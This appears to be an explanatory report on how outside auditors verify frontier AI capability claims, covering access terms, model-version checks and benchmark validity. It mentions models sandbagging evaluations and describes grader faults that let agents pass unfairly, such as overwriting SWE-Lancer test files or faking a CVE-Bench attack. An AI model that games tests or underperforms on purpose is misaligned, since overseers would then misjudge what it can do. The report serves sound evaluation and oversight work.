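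A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. An auditor who can see these probabilities can supply a particular dangerous answer and calculate how likely the model is to produce it, even if the answer is too rare to appear in ordinary testing. The method suits short answers better than long tasks, because a model can complete a long task in too many ways for the auditor to add up their probabilities.

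**Fine-tuning** means training the model further on data the auditor chooses. It can bring out abilities that prompts don't, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the upper limit of what the model can do. It is especially relevant when customers will be able to fine-tune the model themselves.

**Weights and activations.** Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. With full access to both, researchers have found harmful capabilities that tests of inputs and outputs missed. The auditor can also look for internal signs of deception, which is useful when the model might be sandbagging.

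**Test logs and internal reports.** A developer may offer only an assurance, as OpenAI did when it told METR that its internal results didn't contradict METR's findings. Full logs and reports let the auditor see whether a low score came from a real limit of the model, a poor setup or active safeguards. For an audit of a published score, they are probably more useful than access to the weights, because no later experiment can recreate what happened in the original run.

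**Information about training and deployment.** An auditor who knows how much material on biology or hacking was in the training data can choose better tests. An auditor who can read the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model, may find that the model failed a test because it was following those instructions.

**Staff interviews.** Engineers can explain choices that nobody wrote down, such as why they stopped a run early or dropped a set of tasks. Interviews also help auditors find out whether the company follows its written procedures.

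The length of an audit limits how much auditors can do with the access they get. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one to three weeks, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't build a new harness or repeat failed runs. But if access lasts longer, the developer may keep changing the model while the auditor is testing it.

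Deeper access also carries security risks. Output probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its architecture, and leaked records of successful attacks on safeguards would help criminals. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving auditors temporary accounts, or by having auditors work on site. Auditors also need to keep their test tasks secret, because a developer that sees them could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had earlier tried a system that protected both sides, but it worked only on small models that were not in commercial use.

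### From a pilot to embedded evaluators

For its Frontier Risk Report, METR spent 16 February to 16 March 2026 assessing the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about capabilities, monitoring and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

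The companies had no right to approve that public report. METR considered this an improvement on earlier agreements, which had required it to submit some reports for approval. But until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave without the public finding out. The companies could also redact or anonymise anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

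In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

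The METR team arrived at Anthropic in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six received company equipment, desks and access to internal tools, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic can't veto their reports, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks.

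A capability auditor embedded with the developer could save checkpoints as training proceeds and question the testers while they still remember the runs. But embedding also brings the auditor closer to the people whose work is under review, which creates the danger of "cultural capture" that Lilian Edwards described to Krywko.

### Objections to relying on outside evaluators

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) doubts that it is, arguing that METR lacks independence and staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. Embedded evaluators also differ from the bank supervisors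 to whom Amodei compared them, because a bank can't ask a supervisor placed there by a regulator to leave.

Despite depending on developers, METR has publicly criticised them, including in its original criticism of Anthropic's evidence on automated research. Dependence may still affect less visible choices, such as which redactions to contest, and METR's account of its pilot suggests that it does. METR's willingness to criticise also doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority, because a developer can end the arrangement even if METR acts in good faith.

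Another objection is that access alone doesn't produce evidence. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, argues that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports similar doubts about the state of the science and the field's independence. METR's October assessment of Anthropic supports the objection, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. But evaluators still need access. If the developer withholds the logs, even an excellent evaluator can't establish why the original runs failed.

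No official body accredits AI auditors, either, so a developer can hire anyone it likes and call the result an audit. "There's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts," Miles Brundage told Fortune (2026). He and his colleagues want a non-profit overseer modelled on the US board that inspects the auditors of public companies. It would set standards, revoke the credentials of bad auditors and check some audits by having a second auditor repeat them with the same access.

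Strict accreditation could backfire if it came too soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time at the specialised organisations that evaluate the safety of frontier AI, and rules written for current tests may not suit next year's models. They suggest still letting unaccredited specialists do limited technical work on an audit. Until an overseer exists, readers have to judge auditors by their disclosures, so the AEF-1 items are worth demanding even from evaluators who haven't adopted the standard.

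### What the law requires

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside tests of capability. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories whose models could pose large-scale risks must get independent external evaluations in addition to doing their own. They are exempt if the model is similar to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and couldn't find a qualified evaluator. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues listed Meta and the Chinese developers among those that had not signed.

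The Code also requires "appropriate" access for evaluators and treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, about four times as long as evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It doesn't define other aspects of appropriate access in detail. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* proposes black-box access with minimal information for minor updates, grey-box access with substantial information for significant jumps in capability, and white-box access with comprehensive information when a release decision depends on the results. This is the paper's interpretation and does not bind developers.

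The European Commission can also evaluate models itself. The AI Act gives it access through APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on AI risks, draft rules went further and specified access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, as well as every level of access the developer gives its own employees. These powers belong to the Commission, so a private auditor can't invoke them.

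US state laws have so far focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that covers their use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to use any. The law also forbids them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, so a false capability claim can have legal consequences. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require published safety frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but not independent audits.

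Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. MINT Research reports that from 1 January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. A compliance audit examines whether a company did what its policies and the law required. The auditor might confirm that the developer ran every test in its framework but not check whether those tests could have revealed the capability they were meant to detect. Unless regulators decide for them, developers and auditors will have to decide how much of a capability audit to include.

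### The terms for Model M

In the invented example, Model M's developer first offers an external auditor three weeks of API access to the released model with its filters on, and wants to approve the report before publication. On those terms, the auditor could not test the agreed claim, which assumes that refusals and filters are disabled, or promise readers an honest verdict.

After negotiation, the invented developer agrees to give the auditor 20 business days, a helpful-only version of the model, raw reasoning traces, the logs of all 100 original runs and interviews with two engineers who built the harness. It refuses to allow fine-tuning or access to the weights. The fee is fixed, and the developer pays it whatever the verdict. The developer can redact confidential details but can't block publication, and the auditor may disclose that details were redacted and whether the verdict depends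 on them.

These terms amount to AAL-1 with some features of AAL-2. The logs should show whether any of Model M's 69 failures were refusals or technical faults. But the auditor has few ways to detect deliberate underperformance without fine-tuning the model or inspecting its internals, and would have to state that limitation in any verdict that Model M is below 50%.

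## Confirming that the model tested is the model released

A single model name can cover many systems, and a capability claim applies only to the one that was tested. Before examining the tests behind a claim, the auditor has to establish which system produced the scores and whether it is the one people will use.

### One name, many systems

A developer may test a checkpoint, train the model for a few more weeks and release the result under the same name. The released weights then become part of a larger system, with a system prompt, tools and sometimes a router that sends some requests to another model, as happened with Fable 5. To save money, whoever runs the model may quantize it, which means storing each weight with less precision, for example in 8 bits instead of 16.

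The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that the same model can have materially different capabilities depending on which company hosts it, because hosts may limit how much text it can take in, quantize it or format its prompts wrongly. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists further ways to save money, such as cutting the reasoning budget or reusing a stored answer to a similar question.

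Many of these settings change after release, which is known as configuration drift. Brundage and colleagues want automated monitoring for it, because an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

Most research on mismatched models is about providers who secretly serve a cheaper model than the one they advertise. In a capability audit, the opposite mismatch, where the developer releases a stronger system than the one it tested, can be more dangerous. The developer's claim that the model can't do something may then be false even though every score is accurate.

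A developer could also steer the auditor towards its best-behaved system, such as a public chatbot with every filter on, while its own engineers use the same model with more tools and fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole by one component an "abstraction error". The auditor should ask for a list of every system that uses the model, including internal ones, and record which systems each claim covers.

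The best-known mismatch is from April 2025, when Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second, but it belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and had not released. When the released version joined the leaderboard, it ranked 32nd. Meta's announcement mentioned the experimental version, so a careful reader could have noticed the mismatch but could not have known how much difference it made.

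### Statements, version records and file hashes

The weakest check is a written statement from the developer that it tested the model it released. The auditor can get one without any access, and people can hold the developer to it later. But as Song points out, a signed statement comes from the party whose honesty is in question. It can also be wrong by accident if the person signing it doesn't know that a colleague ran some of the tests on an older snapshot.

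Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time. A system prompt telling a model that it was Llama often changed its answer.

Version records are better evidence. The International Network advises evaluators to record the model version, the host, the exact version of the test code and all the settings for every run. The auditor can compare these records with the developer's release records.

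The auditor can check the weights themselves by comparing hashes of the tested and released files. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so if the two hashes match, the files are almost certainly identical. The auditor doesn't need to see the weights, but does need to run the hashing program on the developer's servers or watch someone run it, because a hash sent by email is only the developer's written claim about the file.

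Matching hashes show that the released file answered the test questions only if the harness recorded the hash when it loaded the model, in logs that the developer can't easily edit. The system prompt, tools and serving software need hashes too. If the hashes differ, the auditor doesn't know how much has changed, because a slightly quantized model and a completely different model both produce a new hash.

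### Comparing known scores

The auditor can also give the released model a few tests for which the developer has published scores. This takes only ordinary access and can expose a crude substitution. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on a set of medical questions through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the resellers.

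Matching scores are weaker evidence, because a modified model can score almost the same as the original. Cai and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and a quantized version scored 77.8%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the quantized version scored higher, 33% to 30%. A dishonest provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the original model. A lower score doesn't prove substitution either, because a rerun can score differently for other reasons.

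### Comparing outputs statistically

Even when two models get similar scores, they tend to word their answers differently. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to a reference model, $P$, and to the system under examination, $Q$, and collects several answers to each prompt. For two answers to the same prompt, the similarity is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The test statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is in essence

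$$\text{MMD} = \bar{k}(P,P) + \bar{k}(Q,Q) - 2\,\bar{k}(P,Q),$$

where $\bar{k}(P,P)$ is the average similarity between two answers from the reference, $\bar{k}(Q,Q)$ is the same for the system under examination, and $\bar{k}(P,Q)$ is the average similarity between an answer from one and an answer from the other. If both sets of answers come from the same model, the statistic should be close to zero. To find out whether a larger value could be due to chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles the answers between the two groups and recalculates it. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a value at least as large as the real one.

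In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each system, each up to 50 tokens long. With a false alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were quantized or added a hidden watermark to their text. It was much worse at detecting a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It detected a small amount of further training more than half the time. It also detected every swap between different models except some within the Llama family, where the rate fell to about 75%.

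With those median figures, an alarm is much stronger evidence than a pass, because an alarm multiplies the odds that the model has changed by about 15 (0.774 divided by 0.05), while a pass divides them by only about four.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (model and provider combinations) that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024. They found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published, some by more than a completely different model would have. Each audit cost less than $1. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test, although it had disclosed using quantization, which could affect outputs. Only one other provider had disclosed a change that could do so.

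Cai and colleagues got less encouraging results. For smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time. For larger ones, it did no better than chance when the provider sent only 20% of requests to the quantized version. They also warn of false alarms, because differences in serving software can change a model's outputs. Even with randomness turned off, answers from commercial hosts never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

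The test needs only ordinary access to both systems, but the auditor must be able to trust the reference, which only the developer can supply for a closed model. The auditor should therefore sample from the snapshot whose hash appears in the test logs, using the same software and settings as the released product. If the auditor can also see token probabilities, comparing them is a more sensitive check, though they vary slightly between machines. In either case, a pass covers only the period of measurement, as Zhang and colleagues note about their own checks.

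### Secure hardware

Some recent processors can run a model in a sealed area and attest to what they loaded. The chip calculates a hash of the software and weights and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. If the signed hash matches the one in the test logs, the auditor has good evidence that this machine loaded the same model. The auditor doesn't need access to the weights, but the developer has to use suitable hardware and share the attestations.

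The slowdown can be small. When Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip, the secure mode reduced total output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. But FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary of a research meeting held that May, reports that current versions are typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights are several terabytes. These versions also offer limited protection against sophisticated physical attacks, and the auditor has to trust the manufacturer.

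An attestation can also be accurate but misleading. It covers only one machine, and a router may send most customers' requests to other machines. The signature also stays valid if the attested program passes difficult questions to a second model, so someone has to inspect the program too.

### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular answer came from particular weights without relying on a chip manufacturer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) shows how to do this for whole test results. A zkSNARK is a short proof that someone carried out a calculation correctly, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs, which here are the weights. The developer converts the model into a form suitable for proofs, runs the test, and publishes a proof for each answer along with a hash of the weights.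 The auditor checks the proofs and calculates the score. A user who doubts an answer from the released product can then challenge the developer to prove that it came from weights with the same hash.

South and colleagues demonstrated this only on small models, but proof times have fallen quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on a single GPU. That cost about 6 cents, or $16 per million tokens, and proofs took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. Each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

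Anthropic's FlashProve, also from November 2026, keeps the weights secret and works on a quantized version of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. According to Song, proving takes roughly 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to process the same input. Solberg writes that a proof checks only one output token by default, and that an option to check a whole reply uses a looser standard.

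Both systems prove the output of a modified model that uses only whole-number arithmetic. In Solberg's main test, the modified model and the original agreed on the most likely next token only 86% of the time. A proven score is therefore weak evidence about the released product unless the developer releases the modified version. Song's alternative works with ordinary arithmetic by checking random samples of the calculation, but at its default settings a provider could skip almost half the work and still pass.

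A proof for the test run doesn't show which model customers receive afterwards. Random challenges after release can help check this. If another model produced 1% of answers, 300 challenges would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. Even a perfect proof shows only that the model produced the answers, not that the test was any good. For a closed frontier model in 2026, the most practical approach is usually to record hashes in the logs and compare outputs statistically.

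### When a change calls for a new audit

There is no agreed figure for how much a model can change before it needs a new audit. Brundage and colleagues recommend that each finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important condition is no longer met. They would combine periodic in-depth audits with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major events, such as a new release or a serious incident.

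A statistical difference in outputs is a poor reason by itself to repeat an audit. When Gao and colleagues compared systems on a programming test, the size of that difference explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between systems. An auditor who finds a difference should first retest the capability on a sample of tasks, then repeat the audit if the results could change the verdict.

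Which changes matter depends on the claim. New training, better tools, a larger budget or weaker safeguards can undermine a claim that a model can't do something, while quantization or a shorter input limit is more likely to undermine a claim that it can. Small changes matter most when the score was close to the threshold.

In the invented example, the developer calculates the hash of Model M's released weights while the auditor watches. The hash matches the one in the logs of all 100 original runs, so the 31 successes came from the released weights. The helpful-only version has a different hash because the developer trained it further to stop it refusing. To check whether this training weakened it, the auditor gives both versions 40 harmless programming tasks. The released version solves 33 and the helpful-only version solves 32, which is reassuring, although such a small test could easily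 miss a gap of ten percentage points.

The auditor and the invented developer have already agreed that the claim about Model M stops applying after any further training. They now also agree to retest the model on some of the tasks it failed if it gets a new tool or a higher token limit. They can't yet decide how many new successes should lead to a full audit, because nobody knows how far below 50% the model will score with ten attempts per task.

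## Checking that the tests and graders measure the capability

Once the auditor knows which model produced the scores, they inspect the test suite. In January 2026, NIST published a draft guide to automated tests, NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing a suite, running it and reporting the results. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its July guidance, which leaves out tests in which the model acts as an agent. For those tests, the Network recommends the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025).

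Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the capability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader awards a pass if and only if the agent solved the task. Faults that let weak models pass undermine claims that a model can do something, while faults that make capable models fail undermine claims that it can't.

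### Matching the tasks to the claim

A test has construct validity if it measures the concept it is meant to measure. The Network advises evaluators to define the capability precisely, state what the definition excludes, and measure its components separately. They should then document whether the tasks measure the capability directly, measure something related to it, or predict some real-world outcome. If the tasks only measure something related, evaluators need further evidence for the connection, such as specialists' judgement. They should also read the tasks where possible, because a suite's name and summary may not match its contents.

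For a claim about cyber-attacks, an auditor could list the stages of an attack, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it, spreading through a network and avoiding detection, and count the tasks that cover each one. If no task penalises the model for being noticed, the score provides little evidence of the model's ability to avoid detection.

Ability in one kind of work can be a poor guide to ability in another. METR (2026) reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks. Even within one kind of work, models with similar scores can differ in important ways. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) examines τ-bench Airline, a suite that tests customer service agents. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored similarly, but simulated customers were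 about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's rules.

The Network warns that automatic grading encourages evaluators to test whatever a machine can easily grade. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using a program. A high score on such tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can replace an engineer.

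### Difficulty and saturation

A suite is most useful when its tasks are about as hard as the tasks the claim is about. If they are all much harder, a dangerous model and a harmless one may both score zero, so a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe. If they are all too easy, the suite becomes saturated and no longer separates strong models. The Network recommends comparing scores with a reliable baseline, such as the performance of human experts, to show whether a score of 10% is good or poor.

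Few of the hardest tasks have reliable baselines. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses a suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which would take a person at least eight hours. METR timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. No task takes longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). METR called the suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February 2026, and since May it has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The suite can still show that a model can handle long tasks, but not the longest tasks it can handle.

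The choice of tasks also affects the score. To create this version of the suite, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. Its estimate for one version of GPT-4 then fell by 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. An auditor can check how much the score depends on the choice of tasks by leaving out one category at a time and recalculating. If the verdict depends on one category, the auditor should say so in the report.

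The auditor should ask for the result of every attempt at every task, because an average can hide important patterns. On tasks that took experts between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An attacker who kept trying would gain most on the tasks with mixed results. The auditor can also use the results for individual tasks to estimate how hard each one is. NIST has demonstrated a statistical method for this with 22 models and three popular benchmarks.

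### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues based their checklist on 17 widely used test suites, earlier reports of faults, and their own experience building tests. Ten checks cover how the evaluators set up the tasks, including whether they clear data left over from earlier tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the environment so that it doesn't change after release. A second group of checks depends on the grading method. The auditor checks whether an agent could pass by listing every possible answer if the grader searches a reply for the right one, or whether the tests cover unusual inputs if the grader runs the agent's code. The final 13 checks cover reporting, including whether the suite's creators disclose its known faults and explain how its tasks relate to the capability.

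Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular suites. Seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. The researchers measured the effects of some faults, and also used the checklist to repair an eleventh suite, CVE-Bench:

| Suite and subject | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench Airline: customer service | On 38% of tasks, the right outcome is to change nothing, so an agent that does nothing passes | A useless agent scores 38% |
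| SWE-Lancer: software development | Agents can overwrite the files that test their work | An agent can score 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench: code for graphics chips | The grader varies the numbers in its test inputs but not their shape or layout in memory | About 31 percentage points too high |
| WebArena: using websites | The grader ignores irrelevant additions to an answer, and an AI grader accepts some empty replies | 1.4% to 5.2% too high |
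| CVE-Bench: attacks on web applications | The grader accepts signs of an attack that may not have worked | About 33 percentage points too high |
| OSWorld: operating a computer | Websites changed after the suite's release, breaking 13 of 46 browser tasks | 28 percentage points too low on the browser tasks |

The KernelBench and OSWorld figures come from the work of real agents, whereas those for SWE-Lancer and τ-bench are what an agent could score by exploiting the fault. A model's 40% on SWE-Lancer may therefore be genuine, and the auditor would have to check the logs for overwritten test files to find out. Zhu and colleagues award one point for each check a suite passes, but the total is a poor guide to whether the suite's scores are reliable, because a suite that passes nine of the ten setup checks is still worthless if the one it fails lets every agent read the answers.

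CVE-Bench's graders could pass agents that had not carried out a successful attack. In one type of attack, the attacker makes a database pause whenever a guess about its contents is right, and learns the contents from the delays. The grader looked for the pause command in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. Another task required agents to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server, but they could pass by contacting the server themselves. Zhu and colleagues discovered this after agents passed every time in trial runs, which shows why unexpectedly good results deserve as much attention as bad ones.

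### Broken and unsolvable tasks

The surest way to find out whether a task is solvable is to solve it with the same files, tools and network access the model had. Some suites include a reference solution, a script that completes the task. If the script fails, the task or the grader is broken, or the script is out of date. If there is no script, a specialist can attempt the tasks that no model has solved.

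Auditors can use the pattern of results to decide which tasks to check first. Kirgis and colleagues searched τ-bench Airline for tasks with a success rate below 5% across all agents, and for tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer contradicted the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. When the faulty tasks were removed, the share of tasks that an agent completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, averaged across 13 agents.

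That correction may be too large. Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that agents had failed unfairly, and told the AI models helping them to ignore passing runs. They were therefore unlikely to find tasks that agents had passed undeservedly, although Zhu and colleagues had shown that an agent could pass 38% of this suite by doing nothing. If an auditor checks only the failures, nearly every correction will raise the score.

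Careful reviewers can also disagree about which tasks are broken. A team at Amazon reviewed the same 50 tasks and flagged 24 as broken, but its verdicts matched those of Kirgis and colleagues on only 41 of the 50. An auditor should therefore record the reason for excluding each task and publish the score with and without the exclusions.

### Scoring errors

Even if a task is sound, the grader may mark the model's answer wrongly. HCAST is a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that supplies much of METR's suite. Kirgis and colleagues report that a bug in its scoring led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance by 16%.

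*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) describes grading errors in CORE-Bench, where agents have to reproduce the results of scientific papers from the original code and data. The benchmark's creators ran each paper's code three times and accepted any answer within a range based on the three results. When all three results were identical, the range shrank to a single number, and the grader rejected answers that differed only by a rounding error. Other tasks had several reasonable interpretations, but the grader accepted only one. After checking by hand, the team marked Claude Opus 4.5's answers to eight tasks as correct and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. These changes raised the model's score from 78% to 95%.

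CORE-Bench's creators checked every paper by hand when they built it, but the best agents then scored only about 20%. The grading errors became obvious only when a much stronger agent solved tasks in unexpected ways. A suite that worked well for last year's models may therefore need checking again, and Kapoor recommends manually checking the last unsolved tasks. Rechecking is especially relevant to a claim that a model can't do something, because the grader may be rejecting successes that would disprove the claim.

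Grading errors can also distort measurements of whether agents know when they are likely to fail. If an agent solves a task and is confident in its answer, a faulty answer key that marks the answer wrong makes the agent look overconfident. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that almost every agent appeared better at predicting its own success when the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors.

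An auditor can test a grader without running the model, by submitting answers whose correct mark is known. These should include the reference solution, the same answer in a different format, a nearly correct answer, an empty reply and a list of every plausible answer. If the grader searches for particular words, the auditor can also add "not" in front of the right answer and check whether the altered answer still passes.

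### Checking AI graders against people

Text matching can miss correct descriptions of a laboratory procedure, so developers often use an AI model to grade open-ended answers. The Network advises evaluators to compare the AI grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample of answers. The sample should contain both passes and failures, and the reviewers should mark it without seeing the AI's marks.

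A high rate of agreement between a grader and human reviewers can be misleading. If 90% of the answers are wrong, a grader that fails every answer will agree with accurate reviewers 90% of the time. The auditor therefore needs to know both how often the grader passes bad answers and how often it fails good ones.

In their study of τ-bench, Kirgis and colleagues asked two AI models to identify faulty tasks and compared the results with their own review. GPT-5 flagged 92% of the tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but the researchers agreed with only 66% of its flags. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 96% and 73%. These models could produce a useful shortlist for people to check, but they raised too many false alarms to make the final decision. The researchers did their own review after seeing an initial list from the AI models, which may have increased the agreement.

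The auditor can use the human marks to correct the score. The Network suggests a technique called prediction-powered inference, which in its simplest form estimates the true pass rate as

$$\hat{s} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(h_j - a_j).$$

Here $a$ is the AI grader's mark (1 for a pass and 0 for a failure), $h$ is the human mark, $N$ is the total number of answers, and $n$ is the number in a random sample that people also marked. Suppose the AI grader passes 40% of 1,000 answers. In a sample of 100, people reject nine answers that it passed and accept four that it failed. The average difference is minus five percentage points, so the corrected score is 35%. Because the sample is small, the correction has a margin of error of about plus or minus seven points, so an auditor would need more human marks if the score were close to a threshold.

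### Contamination

Contamination means the model has seen the test tasks or their answers in training, or can find them during the test. Kirgis and colleagues describe agents that found the answers to hacking challenges in online write-ups, and others that found the fix for a software bug in later versions of the project's code. Evaluators can prevent this by cutting off internet access and removing the later versions, but they can't remove what a model learned in training.

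Contamination usually raises scores, so it mainly weakens claims that a model can do something. A low score from a model that has seen the answers is, if anything, stronger evidence that it lacks the ability.

An auditor can compare the model's score on the published suite with its score on private or newly written tasks of the same kind. A much lower score on the private or new tasks suggests contamination, provided they are no harder. CORE-Bench held back a second set of papers for this sort of check. The selection was kept secret, but the papers are public, so a model could still have read them in training.

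In July 2026, NIST launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), a programme that tests models on blind data. According to NIST's road map (2026), outside organisations supply unpublished datasets and developers volunteer their models. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. The programme started with three tests and results from one model, and NIST hopes to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and fields. The first tests cover image and video analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they can't yet help an auditor check claims about cyber-attacks or weapons. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST also cautioned against assuming that early results predict performance across all real-world uses.

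The auditor can also test whether the model remembers the tasks, for example by giving it the first half of a task's description and asking for the rest, or by asking for an arbitrary detail that it could not work out, such as a file name. An exact match on a long or unusual passage is strong evidence that the model has seen the text. Failure to recall anything is much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because a model can learn how to solve a task without memorising the wording, and some developers train models not to recite their training data.

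A third method compares the model's scores on tasks published before and after its training data ends. Newer tasks may be harder, so the auditor also needs to test an older model whose training ended before either set appeared. Suppose the model under audit scores 70% on the earlier tasks and 50% on the later ones, while the older model scores 45% and 35%. The older model's ten-point drop suggests how much harder the later tasks are, so the other ten points of the newer model's 20-point drop may be due to contamination. The auditor should also ask the developer about data added late in training, because the published cutoff date may not cover it.

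Keeping a suite private reduces contamination but makes errors harder to find. An outside researcher, Nicholas Carlini, found the grading errors in CORE-Bench by running the suite and examining the results. An auditor with confidential access to a developer's private tasks can do some of the same checking without publishing the answers.

### Six broken tasks in Model M's suite

In the invented example, Model M's developer supplies a reference solution for each of the 100 private cyber-attack tasks. The auditor runs all the solutions in the developer's harness, and 94 pass. A specialist examines the six tasks whose solutions failed and confirms that they are unsolvable. In four, the program the model is supposed to attack crashes on startup, and in the other two, the harness blocks a connection the attack needs.

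All six unsolvable tasks are among Model M's 69 failures. The audit plan excludes unsolvable tasks from the score, so the invented score becomes 31 out of 94, or 33.0%. The auditor and the developer change the agreed claim to refer to 94 tasks instead of 100.

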